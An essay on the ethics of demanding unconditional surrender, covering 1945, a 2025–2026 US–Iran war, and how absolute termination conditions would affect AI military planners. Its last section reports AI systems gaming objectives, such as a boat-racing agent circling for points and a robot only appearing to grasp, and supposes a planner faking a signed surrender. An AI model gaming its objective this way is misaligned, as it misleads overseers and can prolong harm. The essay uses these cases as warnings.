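In 1956 the University of Oxford proposed to give Truman an honorary degree. Elizabeth Anscombe, who taught philosophy there, opposed it, lost the vote and explained her opposition in a pamphlet, *Mr. Truman's Degree* (Anscombe 1956). Her premise is that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to an end is always murder. By "the innocent" she means people who are neither fighting nor supplying others with the means to fight. A farmer is innocent even if soldiers eat his wheat. The rule does not forbid attacking a dockyard as carefully as possible, knowing that some civilians will die. But she argues that at Hiroshima the Americans set out to kill a city's inhabitants to make their government surrender, so the bombing was murder whatever it achieved.

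That argument does not depend on the demand for unconditional surrender, which she brings in to answer people who say that the bombs saved lives. She largely agrees that they did. Without the bombs the Allies would have invaded, very many soldiers would have died, the Japanese might have massacred their prisoners, and ordinary bombing would have killed large numbers of civilians. But this was true only "given the conditions", which the Allies had set themselves by fixing on an unlimited objective and disregarding Japan's wish to negotiate. In her view, they could not excuse a massacre on the ground that they had been planning something worse.

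Anscombe calls the insistence on unconditional surrender "the root of all evil" and thinks its connection with ferocious methods is obvious. She doesn't explain the connection, but presumably it is that a country seeking complete submission has to break the enemy's will, and there is always some harsher measure that might do it. A country that only wants a province can stop fighting once it holds that province.

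The history only partly supports Anscombe's account. Britain was already bombing German cities to terrorize their inhabitants in 1942, before Roosevelt announced the demand. She also makes the Japanese sound readier to negotiate than they were, since in July 1945 Togo would not name any terms even to his own ambassador. Her argument still holds, because it depends only on the weaker claim that the Allies could have made a definite offer and didn't.

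Anscombe is more careful about Germany. According to Oxford University Press, she had used a similar argument as an undergraduate to criticize the decision to fight Nazi Germany. By 1956 she found it "very intelligible" that the Allies would not make peace with Hitler, but asked whether this obliged them to refuse all terms. They might have outlined the terms they would offer a German government without him.

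### Walzer on Germany and Japan

The American political theorist Michael Walzer agrees that a just war has limits, but thinks Nazi Germany was an exception. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argues that a country should stop fighting once it has achieved its legitimate aims or can achieve them politically, and that making soldiers fight beyond that point is a crime akin to aggression. Against an ordinary aggressor, the legitimate aims are to repel the attack and get reasonable security against another. They do not include conquering the aggressor and replacing its government, because its people have a right to their own political life, even under a bad regime.

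Walzer allows conquest only when a regime threatens something as basic as the survival of whole peoples, and when the threat comes from the nature of the regime and will not pass. The Nazis met both conditions. The Allies were therefore right to refuse to negotiate with Nazi leaders, and to recognize no German government until they had occupied the country and set up a new one. If the Germans had overthrown Nazism themselves, conquest would have been morally unnecessary. Walzer is inclined to think that the generals who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 would still have had to surrender unconditionally, because they were deeply implicated in his war.

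Walzer argues that Japan was engaged in "a more ordinary sort of military expansion". The Allies had to defeat it and could restrict its armed forces, but they had no right to overthrow its government. This undercuts Stimson's defence of the bomb as a way to avert a much larger slaughter, because the Americans themselves would have carried out that slaughter by invading Japan and continuing to burn its cities. The British in 1940, by contrast, could say that the Nazis might win and enslave them if they did not bomb German cities. Walzer concludes that the Americans owed the Japanese people "an experiment in negotiation", and that using the bomb without trying one was "a double crime".

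Walzer's description of Japan's aggression as ordinary is the weakest part of his argument. That description is hard to accept when millions of Chinese had died in the Japanese invasion. He also seems to have softened his view in a preface to the 2006 edition, where he treats both Japan and Germany as cases of justified regime change. He defends the constitution that the Americans imposed on Japan, including its article on the equality of the sexes, partly because the Japanese can vote to repeal it. Walzer could still say that a country that wins a just war may be entitled to impose reforms, even if it would have been wrong to prolong the war to get them. But he would then have to explain how the Americans could have imposed a constitution without first demanding Japan's submission.

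### What Rawls thought the Japanese people were owed

John Rawls, an American political philosopher who had served as an infantryman in the Pacific, argues in *50 Years After Hiroshima* (1995) that a decent democracy fights for a just and lasting peace with its present enemy. It must therefore treat the enemy's people as future partners. Rawls holds the leaders of an undemocratic state responsible for the war, but not its civilians, whom the leaders keep in ignorance, or most of its soldiers, whom they conscript. The democracy must respect the human rights of both groups and tell them publicly during the war that they will have a government of their own and a decent life afterwards.

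Rawls considers calculations about saving lives last, and only within these limits. He makes one exception, for an extreme crisis such as the one Britain faced when it stood alone against Germany. He thinks this exception had lapsed by the battle of Stalingrad at the latest and never applied to the United States in its war with Japan.

Rawls therefore judged that Truman failed as a statesman by not trying to negotiate before the Americans burned Japan's cities. Rawls knew that Tokyo was deluding itself about Soviet help, but he took this as a reason to talk, since talks could have corrected the mistake. He added that Americans owed the attempt to the Japanese people, but "whether to their government is another matter".

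Only Japan's government could negotiate, and the army could block anything it proposed. Rawls also makes a bargain look easier than it was when he writes that the emperor ordered the surrender after hearing from Washington that he could stay on the throne. The Byrnes note, Washington's reply to Japan, had not promised that.

His rule about public assurances does not depend on any of this, because a winner can follow it without negotiating. The Allies went a good way towards meeting it in the Potsdam Declaration. They did worse with Germany, issuing no joint assurance to its people until February 1945.

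### When must a just war end?

Whether the Allies were right to go to war with Japan does not settle whether they were right to keep fighting in August 1945. The political philosopher Darrel Moellendorf developed this distinction into a general theory in *Jus ex Bello* (2008), named for his Latin term for the ethics of getting out of a war. David Rodin, another philosopher, independently developed similar ideas. Moellendorf sets four conditions for continuing a war. It must still remedy or prevent a serious injustice, it must be likely to succeed, the good it will do must be worth the harm, and no diplomatic remedy may be available. He expects leaders to take the initiative in creating a diplomatic remedy, so they can't meet the last condition by waiting for an offer.

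The main dispute is whether past deaths count when leaders weigh a war's good against its harm. Moellendorf (2015), in *Ending Wars*, imagines a just cause worth at most 10,000 deaths. Through bad luck, the army has killed 10,000 people with only nine-tenths of the job done, and finishing will kill another 1,000. Rodin and the philosopher Jeff McMahan would count only future good and harm, so the army may go on if the last tenth of the job is worth 1,000 lives. Rodin (2015), in *The War Trap*, calls this a sunk-cost dilemma, because it can be right to continue a war that is unjust when judged as a whole.

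Moellendorf rejects this way of counting because each new round of killing can look worthwhile while the total grows without limit. But a fixed limit also has strange results. Lazar shows this in *Moral Sunk Costs* with the example of a lever that may save five people from a runaway trolley. If a pull fails, it kills one bystander, another takes his place, and the trolley comes round again. Someone who ignores past deaths will keep pulling however many bystanders have died, while someone who allows only one death must let the five die after a single failure, even if the next pull would risk no more than a bystander's finger. Lazar suggests that the reasons for pursuing a goal weaken as the harm from failed attempts grows, but never disappear.

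### The test in August 1945

If Rodin and McMahan are right, Truman could not, on the morning of 6 August, justify further killing by pointing to the Americans who had died at Pearl Harbor or on Okinawa. George Weigel of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a Washington research institute, argues in *The Policy and the Options* (1995) that voters would have turned on a president who did not vindicate "their children's sacrifice". He may be right about how voters would have reacted, but that would not show that further killing was morally justified.

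Giving meaning to past deaths is not a moral reason for causing new ones. The Oxford philosopher Cécile Fabre argues in *War Exit* (2014) that if it could justify killing by itself, soldiers would be allowed to kill people without averting any threat. If the new killing must also serve the original just cause, then that cause already justifies it, and the appeal to the dead adds no justification.

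Truman had to compare the existing demand with the best alternative he could have offered. Stimson's clause about the dynasty is the obvious alternative, since it left the rest of the Potsdam terms in place. Omitting it left the Allies free to abolish the monarchy and slightly freer to reform Japan, but it also risked a longer war.

Even if the clause promising that Japan could keep its monarchy had only a one-in-ten chance of ending the war before Hiroshima, omitting it led to an expected 10,000 to 20,000 deaths, a tenth of the toll of the two atomic bombs, in addition to deaths elsewhere in Asia. The freedom to abolish a monarchy that the Americans then decided to keep did not justify that many deaths. This conclusion would change if the promise had been about as likely to lengthen the war, but that seems unlikely because Japan's generals were already holding out for more than the throne.

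The answer holds even when past deaths are counted. Moellendorf counts them against the war, which makes further killing harder to justify. He also argues that killing within the limit is still wrong if less killing could achieve the same result. *Two Conceptions of the Proportionality Budget for Jus Ex Bello* (Moellendorf 2023) considers setting the limit by a principle that could be justified to the people who might die. Under such a principle, it is hard to see how leaving out Stimson's clause could have been justified to a family in Hiroshima.

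The generals' three other conditions, by contrast, might have let the Japanese army recover and attack its neighbours again. Refusing them served an important purpose, but it might also have led to a great many deaths. Whether refusing was justified then depends on the risk of another war, which nobody could measure. The Allies had a reasonable case for refusing, but not for failing to find out whether a smaller concession would have been enough.

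### Replies to the critics

Defenders of the demand often say that some regimes are too dangerous or too criminal to leave in power. In a later chapter on the aftermath of war, Walzer himself writes that nobody on the Allied side imagined a just end to the war with Hitler still in office. Newman, in the journal *Poroi*, applies this argument to Japan, where he thinks the same imperial drive would have returned within a generation. Weigel also counts the dismantling of Japanese militarism as a legitimate war aim.

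This reply mostly succeeds against Walzer's premise that Japan only had to be defeated. Civilians had so little control over Japan's army that the Allies could reasonably think their security required political change as well as military victory. The reply is less effective against Anscombe, because removing a regime is a definite aim that a government can announce in advance along with its other terms.

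Fabre offers a more careful defence. She divides the demand made of Germany into a refusal to negotiate and a refusal to recognize any successor to the Nazi government. She argues that the winner may refuse to negotiate with a regime that has lost its claim to speak for its people, as long as the imposed terms protect those people's basic rights. She calls such a surrender "unconditional within the constraints of morality", but adds that refusing to negotiate is wrong when a lasting and justifiable peace requires concessions. Her argument supports the demand made of Nazi Germany better than it supports the Allies' silence about the future of the Japanese throne.

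A second common reply is that people keep dying during negotiations. Weigel argues that waiting would have meant the deaths of tens of thousands of Allied prisoners, whom the Japanese were preparing to kill. Civilians in Japanese-occupied Asia were also in danger. He is disputing Rawls's view that the Americans could have avoided the bombings with few further casualties because the war was "effectively over".

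It is a good argument against a long pause in the fighting. But the Allies could have made a better offer without pausing, just as they issued the Potsdam Declaration while their bombers were still attacking Japan. And if many people were dying every day, the Allies had more reason to include a promise that might have ended the war sooner. Weigel also maintains that the declaration, "properly interpreted", already allowed a constitutional monarchy. If that is right, the Allies would have conceded nothing by saying so plainly.

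The Allies can also answer Anscombe by arguing that their objective was not unlimited, because they announced limits. Churchill told Parliament in February 1944 that the demand did not entitle the victors to behave barbarously or to blot out Germany, and that they were bound "by our own consciences to civilization". Walzer goes further and says that no nation can surrender unconditionally in the moral sense, since even a criminal who gives himself up keeps the right not to be tortured.

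Churchill's account of what the demand meant is right, but it is less reassuring as a promise. When he gave it, his conscience did not stop him from letting British bombers attack the centres of German cities, and he did not question bombing "simply for the sake of increasing the terror" until the spring of 1945. His conscience also did not restrain the Red Army. Fabre thinks some German commanders had at least a provisional justification for fighting on in East Prussia that April, so that civilians and soldiers could escape Soviet killings and rapes.

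If the winner will in fact respect people's basic rights, however, Fabre argues that a government fighting an unjust war it cannot win may have a duty to surrender, even if the demand is wrongful, because continuing to fight would expose its own people to more harm. By that standard, Japan's leaders should have accepted the Potsdam Declaration in July, whatever its faults.

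## Have governments since 1945 kept to such demands?

Weisiger counts only one demand for unconditional surrender since 1945 as sincere, the one Iran made in its war with Iraq, and Iran eventually gave it up. American leaders made similar demands of North Korea in 1950 and of Iran in 2025 and 2026. They stopped seeking North Korea's surrender within a year, and Iran has not surrendered.

In 1950 General MacArthur commanded the United Nations forces in Korea while still running the occupation of Japan. On 1 October, with the North Korean army in retreat, he called on its commander to lay down his arms under whatever supervision MacArthur directed. He promised that prisoners would be cared for and sent home, but offered the North Korean government nothing. By 9 October, when he repeated the call, his troops were crossing the 38th parallel, the old border, and the UN General Assembly had endorsed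 a unified Korea.

In late November Chinese armies drove MacArthur's forces back into the South. Another attempt to conquer the North would have risked a much bigger war with China, so in 1951 Truman settled for seeking a ceasefire near the old border. The armistice of July 1953 left the North Korean government in power.

### The cease-fire of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. Four days later, before US bombers had joined the attack, President Donald Trump posted "UNCONDITIONAL SURRENDER!" on social media. Three minutes earlier, according to his *Truth Social Posts of June 17, 2025*, he had written that he knew where Iran's supreme leader was hiding.

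Reporters asked Trump the next day what he meant by "unconditional surrender." He said it meant "I give up. No more," after which the Americans would blow up Iran's nuclear equipment, according to the transcript *Remarks on the Installation of New White House Flagpoles* (Trump 2025). He also said that Iran wanted to negotiate and that it was not too late for a deal.

American bombers hit three Iranian nuclear sites that weekend, and on 23 June Trump announced a "Complete and Total CEASEFIRE" between Israel and Iran (Fortune, 2025). Iran had not surrendered, the Italian news agency Adnkronos noted in *Iran, Trump demands 'unconditional surrender', last time during 12-day War* (2026). According to The New York Times' *Iran has been consistent in war*, the fighting died down without a formal agreement. Davenport (2026) writes in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear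 Talks* that Iran then stopped cooperating with the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency and kept its nuclear inspectors away from the bombed sites. The cease-fire lasted eight months, until the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026.

### The demand of March 2026

The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On 2 March Trump said he wanted to destroy Iran's navy and its ability to make missiles, keep the country from ever getting a nuclear weapon, and stop it from arming militias abroad (Axios, *Trump's evolving endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes*, 2026). He expected this to take four or five weeks.

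On 6 March, a few hours after Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that other countries had begun to mediate, Trump wrote, "There will be no deal with Iran except UNCONDITIONAL SURRENDER!" He added that America and its allies would help rebuild Iran once it had surrendered and had "GREAT & ACCEPTABLE" leaders (Washington Examiner, *Trump says there will be no deal with Iran*, 2026). He had already claimed a role in choosing the next supreme leader and ruled out Khamenei's son Mojtaba. Taken literally, Trump was refusing to negotiate and claiming some authority over a defeated Iran, as the Allies had over the states they defeated in 1945.

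Trump loosened the demand the same day. He told Axios (2026) that surrender could mean that the Iranians announced it, or that they could no longer fight "because they don't have anyone or anything to fight with." His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said Iran would be in a state of unconditional surrender once the president decided that it posed no threat, "whether they say it themselves or not" (PBS NewsHour, *Leavitt clarifies what Trump's demand for Iran's 'unconditional surrender' means*, 2026).

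The next day, Trump said the Iranians could either "cry uncle" or have nobody left to do so. Iran had just apologized to neighbouring states for firing on them, and Trump called the apology a surrender too, according to *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One, 3.7.26* (2026), a transcript published by Senate Democrats. *Trump's flip-flopping gives juice to critics* (Madhani, 2026) reported that by 11 March he sounded willing to see one hard-line ayatollah replace another.

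Iran meanwhile attacked vessels in the Strait of Hormuz, closing the narrow passage through which the Gulf states ship their oil. On 7 April Trump threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight", but he announced a two-week cease-fire 88 minutes before his own deadline. He said the United States had met and exceeded all its military objectives, according to MPR News' *How Trump went from threatening Iran's annihilation* (2026). Pakistan had led the mediation, with quiet help from China. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) left open whether the threat had made Iran negotiate or just given Trump a way out of an unpopular war.

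Talks in Islamabad then failed, and the United States began blockading Iran's ports. Vice President JD Vance said he had left the Iranians a "final and best offer". Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, complained that Iran had been close to an understanding when it met "maximalism, shifting goalposts, and blockade" (Michigan Public's *U.S. military to block ships from Iran's ports after peace talks fail* (2026)).

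### What each side got in June 2026

Trump and Pezeshkian signed a 14-point memorandum of understanding on 17 June (NPR, *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement*, 2026). Both governments declared the war over and gave themselves 60 days, or longer if they agreed, to negotiate a final deal.

The United States got the strait reopened, with no tolls for 60 days. Iran repeated its pledge never to build nuclear weapons and agreed to keep its nuclear programme unchanged during the talks. It also agreed in principle to deal with its stock of enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it on site under inspection.

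In return, the United States promised to lift the blockade within 30 days, let Iran sell oil at once, and release its frozen funds. A final deal would end all sanctions, withdraw American forces from the area around Iran, and include a plan worth at least $300 billion to rebuild the country. Trump denied that any of this money would be American.

Axios' *Trump settles for Iran deal that falls short of his promises* (2026) sets the memorandum against what he had asked for before the war and in its first weeks:

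| Trump's earlier demand | The memorandum |
|---|---|
| Total surrender | A cease-fire with promises on both sides |
| A say in choosing Iran's supreme leader | A mutual promise not to interfere in internal affairs |
| No nuclear enrichment | Enrichment left to later talks |
| No ballistic missiles | No mention |
| No money for allied militias | No mention |

The next day Marc Caputo of Axios told Trump that this didn't look like unconditional surrender. Trump answered, "Well, it really probably is unconditional surrender," according to Mediaite's *Reporter Gobsmacked as Trump Claims He Got 'Unconditional Surrender' From Iran*. It was not unconditional surrender in the ordinary sense, since the United States had made a long list of promises and Iran had not surrendered.

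Trump gave a more convincing explanation in the same interview. He said he could have bombed Iran for another two or three weeks, but the strait would have stayed closed, and that "could cause a worldwide depression" (Axios 2026). If Iran had really surrendered unconditionally, he would not have had to give it anything in return for reopening the strait. Mojtaba Khamenei, who had become supreme leader despite Trump's objections, announced that day that he had permitted the signing, although he had a "different view" of what the memorandum should include.

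### From cease-fire to blockade

The cease-fire began to break down about two weeks after Pakistan announced it, when the United States accused Iran of attacking two ships with drones and retaliated. On 7 July, after strikes on three more ships, American forces hit dozens of targets in Iran and Washington reinstated its oil sanctions, according to a timeline in The Journal. Trump declared the cease-fire "over" the next day, three weeks after signing the memorandum. He still let his negotiators continue the talks, Reuters reported in *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over* (Holland and Alashray 2026).

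By mid-August the talks had made no progress, according to an Iranian source in The Irish Times' *No progress in talks aimed at reviving interim Iran-US deal* (2026). On 19 August Trump announced the "most crushing economic operation" ever taken against any country, which relied on a renewed blockade. After his party lost heavily in the November midterm elections, he said he would soon decide whether to end the war or "destroy what is left" of Iran (International Business Times' *Trump Teases Imminent Decision on Whether to 'Destroy What is Left'* (2026)). *Breakthrough ahead?* (Ben Ari, 2026) reported that the American military was preparing a new task force to stop weapons and sanctioned goods from crossing Iran's land borders and the Caspian Sea, while Qatar tried to mediate.

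Iran had increased its own demands by then. On 30 November its security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, told CNN that Trump lacked the courage to admit defeat. He insisted on seven conditions, which Iran has not published. Ackerman (2026) writes in *Iran To Trump* that they are generally understood to include compensation, an end to sanctions and the blockade, and some Iranian control over the strait. Ackerman joked that Rezaei seemed to expect Washington to surrender unconditionally.

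On 7 December 2026 ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described the talks as stalled. The two countries were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring. The United States was enforcing its blockade, and Iran said it controlled the strait and had attacked ships passing through it. Araghchi said that diplomacy was still possible but that "there is no trust".

### How does this compare with 1945?

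Trump could not impose his will on Iran as the Allies eventually did on their enemies. Roosevelt was prepared to land an army in Europe and fight for years, whereas Trump planned a short air and sea campaign and said on 7 March that he would use ground troops only for "a very good reason". The Arab Center, a research institute in Washington, judged in *Will Trump "Finish the Job" in Iran?* that unconditional surrender would require a full invasion. *Iran and the chimera of capitulation* (2026), a commentary republished by Dartmouth College, argues that such surrenders are rare in modern history because they require total war.

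Iran also had more to bargain with than Germany or Japan had at the end of the Second World War. Its navy was largely gone, but it could still keep tankers out of the strait, and more American bombing made that easier. Stephen N R concludes in *Trump demanded unconditional surrender. Iran forced a deal* that Iran lost heavily on the battlefield and then used the disruption to the oil trade as leverage. The bargain seems to fit Kecskemeti's account, since Washington made concessions to get Iran to give up something American forces could not easily take.

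The Iranian state also stayed intact. The Allies dissolved Germany's government and put Japan's under MacArthur's orders, but Iran replaced its dead leader with his son and kept governing itself. An editorial in the Jewish Times, *What Victory in Iran Might Actually Look Like*, makes Kecskemeti's point that somebody must have the authority to order a surrender. The Americans and Israelis put that authority at risk by killing one layer of Iranian leaders after another.

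The biggest difference is who decided that the demand had been met. The Byrnes note was ambiguous about Japan's emperor, but Japanese representatives still signed a surrender and let an occupying army land. In 2026 the White House said that Trump alone would determine when Iran had surrendered. This let him call almost any outcome a surrender and stop fighting, an option Roosevelt had denied himself. It also meant that no particular action by Iran would meet the demand, and that calling the memorandum a surrender did not oblige Iran to act as if it had lost.

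### Did the demand help or hurt?

Edmund Fitton-Brown of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish research institute in Washington, called the demand "a helpful statement" in FDD's *Trump Demands Tehran Regime's 'Unconditional Surrender'* (2026). He thought it showed that the United States would not leave hardliners in control in return for concessions that might have been acceptable before the war. He admitted America could not enforce a surrender without a larger military commitment, but hoped Iran's opposition could overthrow the government. An opinion piece on Israel National News argues that Iran has been at war with America since 1979, so the choice is whether to end the conflict decisively or let it continue indefinitely. Leavitt said in late March that military pressure had created "maximum leverage" for diplomacy (JNS's *White House* 2026).

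Critics expected the demand to make a settlement harder. Reuters warned of this on the day Trump made the demand, in a report quoted by the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money in *Trump demands unconditional surrender in what is not a war, legally speaking* (2026). Danny Citrinowicz, an Israeli expert on Iran, told Axios that the regime would not surrender, so the campaign would have to continue until the regime collapsed, and people would regard anything less as a failure. *Today's Iran is like Japan in 1944* (The Japan Times, 2026) compared Iran to Japan at the start of the big air raids on Tokyo, nine months before Japan surrendered. *Trump May Not Be Able to End This War*, by Banihashemi and Poast in The Atlantic, argued that the Islamic Republic was built to endure crises, so neither demanding its surrender nor declaring victory and leaving was likely to end the war.

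The June memorandum is strong evidence against Fitton-Brown's position, because it was the kind of halfway outcome he hoped the demand would prevent. The bombing and the blockade may well have given Trump leverage, but it is hard to find anything in the 14 points that he gained by demanding "unconditional surrender".

Citrinowicz was right about the politics. Trump stopped well short of bringing down the regime, and Senator Bill Cassidy, a fellow Republican, called the result "the worst foreign policy blunder in decades". Trump would have found a modest agreement easier to defend if he had not first promised a surrender.

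It is less clear that the demand lengthened the war. Trump loosened it within hours and agreed to a cease-fire within five weeks, so Iran never faced a fixed refusal to negotiate, as Germany did from 1943. Araghchi's April complaint about maximalism gives the critics some support, although he was describing what American negotiators asked for in Islamabad and had his own reasons to blame them. In December he gave a different reason for Iran's distrust, saying that the Americans had repeatedly started wars during negotiations or broken agreements.

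## What would an absolute termination condition do to an AI planner?

In 2026 the White House could decide for itself whether Iran had surrendered. An AI planner, a system that proposes or chooses military courses of action in pursuit of a stated aim, has less freedom to make that judgment. Someone has to give it a termination condition, which defines when it should treat the war as finished and stop. If a commander writes "the enemy has surrendered unconditionally" and allows no exceptions, the termination condition is absolute, and the planner has to meet it in full, whatever the consequences and however unlikely surrender becomes.

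An AI planner with an absolute termination condition could keep a war going long after a settlement had become the better choice. It could also misjudge whether the enemy had surrendered, and the events of August 1945 suggest that this is the harder problem.

### Three ways to write down a war aim

Computer scientists usually describe planning under uncertainty by listing the possible situations, the actions available in each, the chance that an action leads from one situation to another, and a penalty for each action. The planner looks for the course of action that reaches a goal with the lowest total penalty. In the usual version, the designer assumes that at least one course of action is certain to reach the goal eventually. This can be called a must-reach goal, because failure is not among the outcomes the planner compares.

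Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, studied planning problems in which the goal can become unreachable. A dead end is a situation from which no action leads to the goal, such as a robot lying at the bottom of a staircase. If every plan carries some risk of a dead end, every plan has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't be used to rank a careful plan above a reckless one. For a war planner, a dead end might be an enemy whose government has collapsed, leaving nobody with the authority to surrender.

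One fix is to rank the chance of success above cost. The planner finds the plans most likely to reach the goal and uses cost only to choose among them. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbers on Mount Everest, who value their own lives infinitely and consider expense only after making the ascent as safe as possible. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (2023) also ranks the chance of success first, but its second criterion is the length of the route instead of its cost.

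A war planner that ranked surrender above every other goal would choose a 91 percent chance of surrender at a cost of 5,000 over a 90 percent chance at a cost of 50. It would compare costs only between plans with equal chances of surrender. Even then, it would average costs only over the attempts that succeed, so losses in campaigns that never produced a surrender would not count.

The other fix is to give failure a finite penalty. Kolobov and colleagues imagine someone who remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time, while a cheap flight with a connection might not. Missing the concert wastes only the price of the ticket, so the cheap flight is the sensible choice. A planner with a finite penalty gives up and accepts the penalty as soon as the expected cost of reaching the goal equals or exceeds it.

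### Fight on or concede a point?

Suppose an enemy offers to surrender if the winner concedes one point, such as the future of a throne. The winner values that point at 40, and each further month of war does 10 units of harm, on whatever scale the commander has told the planner to use. Each month, the enemy has a chance h of dropping its condition and surrendering fully. The average wait is then 1/h months, so holding out does 10/h units of harm on average.

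| Monthly chance of full surrender (h) | Average wait | Expected cost of holding out | Planner with a weighed goal | Planner with an absolute condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 months | 20 | Fights on | Fights on |
| 0.25 | 4 months | 40 | No difference | Fights on |
| 0.1 | 10 months | 100 | Settles | Fights on |
| 0.02 | 50 months | 500 | Settles | Fights on |

The last column covers both the must-reach goal and the top-ranked goal, which differ only if h is zero. As long as h stays above zero, a planner that waits long enough is certain to get a surrender, and a settlement doesn't count as one. If h is zero, the must-reach goal leaves the planner with no finite-cost plan. Under Kolobov and colleagues' definition, the top-ranked goal then gives every plan the same score, so withdrawing ranks no higher than bombing a country that cannot surrender.

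All the planners keep fighting in the first row, so a military staff that tested its planner only in exercises where the enemy was close to collapse would see nothing wrong with an absolute condition.

The table also depends on the planner knowing h, which nobody did in 1945. Suppose the planner is initially 80 percent sure that h is 0.5 and otherwise takes it to be 0.1. Each month without a surrender makes the lower figure more likely, because an enemy holds out through a month nine times in ten if h is 0.1 and only half the time if h is 0.5. Another month of fighting is worthwhile while the chance of surrender in that month is above 0.25. The planner's estimate of that chance begins at 0.42. It falls to 0.26 after three months without a surrender and to 0.21 after the fourth, when the planner with a weighed goal settles. The 40 it has already spent doesn't affect that decision. A planner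 with an absolute condition can work out the same estimates, but they don't change what it does.

A commander can also create an absolute condition by accident. If the penalty for conceding the point is 600 instead of 40, a planner given the weighed goal fights on in every row of the table. Kolobov and colleagues show that, in general, a finite penalty for failure above some threshold produces exactly the same behaviour as an infinite one. They knew of no principled way to find the threshold in advance. In their tests on standard planning puzzles, they chose a penalty of 500 by looking at the problems, and it was always high enough.

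Setting the penalty for failure too low causes a different problem. In one of the paper's examples, the planner can take a sure route with a cost of 3 or a gamble with a cost of 1 that fails half the time. If the penalty for failure is 4, both choices have an expected cost of 3, and the planner may pick the gamble. So a weighed goal works well only if somebody has decided roughly how much fighting the disputed point is worth. In July 1945, Truman would have had to say how many lives he would sacrifice to keep open the option of abolishing the Japanese monarchy, and a politician might well prefer not to put that number in writing.

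### Did Japan surrender on 10 August 1945?

On 10 August 1945, Japan offered to surrender if the emperor kept his prerogatives. Stimson was ready to accept the offer, while Byrnes took it as a refusal of unconditional surrender. An AI planner with an absolute termination condition would have had to classify the message as meeting the condition or not, and the result would have depended on how someone had worded that condition months earlier.

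| Test written in advance | 10 August | 14 August | 2 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan announces that it accepts the Potsdam Declaration | Met | Met | Met |
| Japan accepts it without any reservation | Not met | Unclear | Met |
| All Japanese forces have stopped fighting | Not met | Not met | Nearly met |
| The Japanese state, as well as its forces, surrenders unconditionally | Not met | Not met | Arguable |

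The second row is unclear on 14 August because the Japanese note neither repeated nor withdrew the reservation about the emperor. The last row is arguable even after the ceremony on the *Missouri*, where the Japanese proclaimed the unconditional surrender of their armed forces. A planner that applied this test literally might have kept attacking a country that was already disarming.

A planner that used the first test would have stopped on 10 August. That would have saved lives in the short run but let the emperor keep his claim to his prerogatives.

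Truman avoided both mistakes by halting the atomic bombing and sending the Byrnes note, which neither accepted nor rejected Japan's message. In the example's terms, that message was strong evidence that h had risen sharply. Full surrender might be only days away, so it made sense to ask a question before doing anything irreversible. A termination condition that is either met or unmet gives a planner no reason to treat an offer that almost meets it differently from no offer at all.

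The wrong event can also satisfy a loose test. A planner that treated Castellano's signature on the Italian armistice as the end of the Italian campaign might have begun moving divisions elsewhere a week before Salerno. In 2026, Trump's own label for the Iran memorandum was enough to satisfy a loose test.

AI systems have often satisfied an objective as written without achieving its purpose. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It scored higher than human players on average while crashing into other boats, catching fire and never finishing the race. The next year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's judgments of video clips to train a simulated robot to grasp an object.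 The robot learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

A signature is also a proxy for the end of resistance. Suppose designers train a planner to produce a signed surrender as quickly as possible. The fastest way might be to find a captured general who will sign anything, or to recognize a friendly faction as the enemy's government and accept its surrender. The document would be formally valid, but the enemy's army would still be fighting. Adding requirements to rule this out makes the opposite failure more likely, because a real surrender may not meet all of them.

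### The case for an absolute condition

The most obvious attraction of an absolute termination condition is its simplicity. Soldiers, allies and voters can all remember "unconditional surrender", and a commander who uses it doesn't have to decide how much it matters whether an enemy monarch keeps the throne. But the table of tests for August 1945 shows that only the phrase is simple. Anyone who has to say what would count as a surrender soon faces the questions the phrase seemed to avoid.

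A better argument for an absolute condition is that it resists manipulation, because a planner that ignores h can't be swayed by a distorted estimate of it. An enemy that knows it is facing a weighed goal has a reason to look stubborn. If it can push the planner's estimate of h from 0.3 down to 0.2, it wins the disputed point without becoming any stronger. Japan's generals hoped to do something like this on Kyushu. The planner's own side can distort the estimate too. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American nuclear first strike. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how the Soviets fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already thought about American aggressiveness.

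But an absolute condition can be manipulated through the planner's test for surrender. If the test is literal, one hard-liner who gets an extra clause into a message, as Baron Hiranuma did, can keep the war going against the wishes of most of his government. A loose test lets the enemy sign and then hide its weapons.

An argument about credibility goes back to Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote about bargaining in the nuclear age. In a game of chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other has to. Schelling also imagined two climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but one can step closer to the edge and raise the risk of an accident until the other gives in.

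Schwartz and Horowitz apply this to automated nuclear weapons. Leaders who threaten a nuclear strike may be bluffing, because carrying out the threat could destroy their own country. That risk doesn't affect a computer's decision unless someone programs it to, so handing the decision to a computer might make the threat more believable. The researchers tested this idea with members of the British Parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia and a randomly chosen Russian threat meant to stop NATO countries from helping Estonia. In some versions Russia made a vague threat, in others it explicitly mentioned nuclear weapons, and in others it said that an automated system would launch them.

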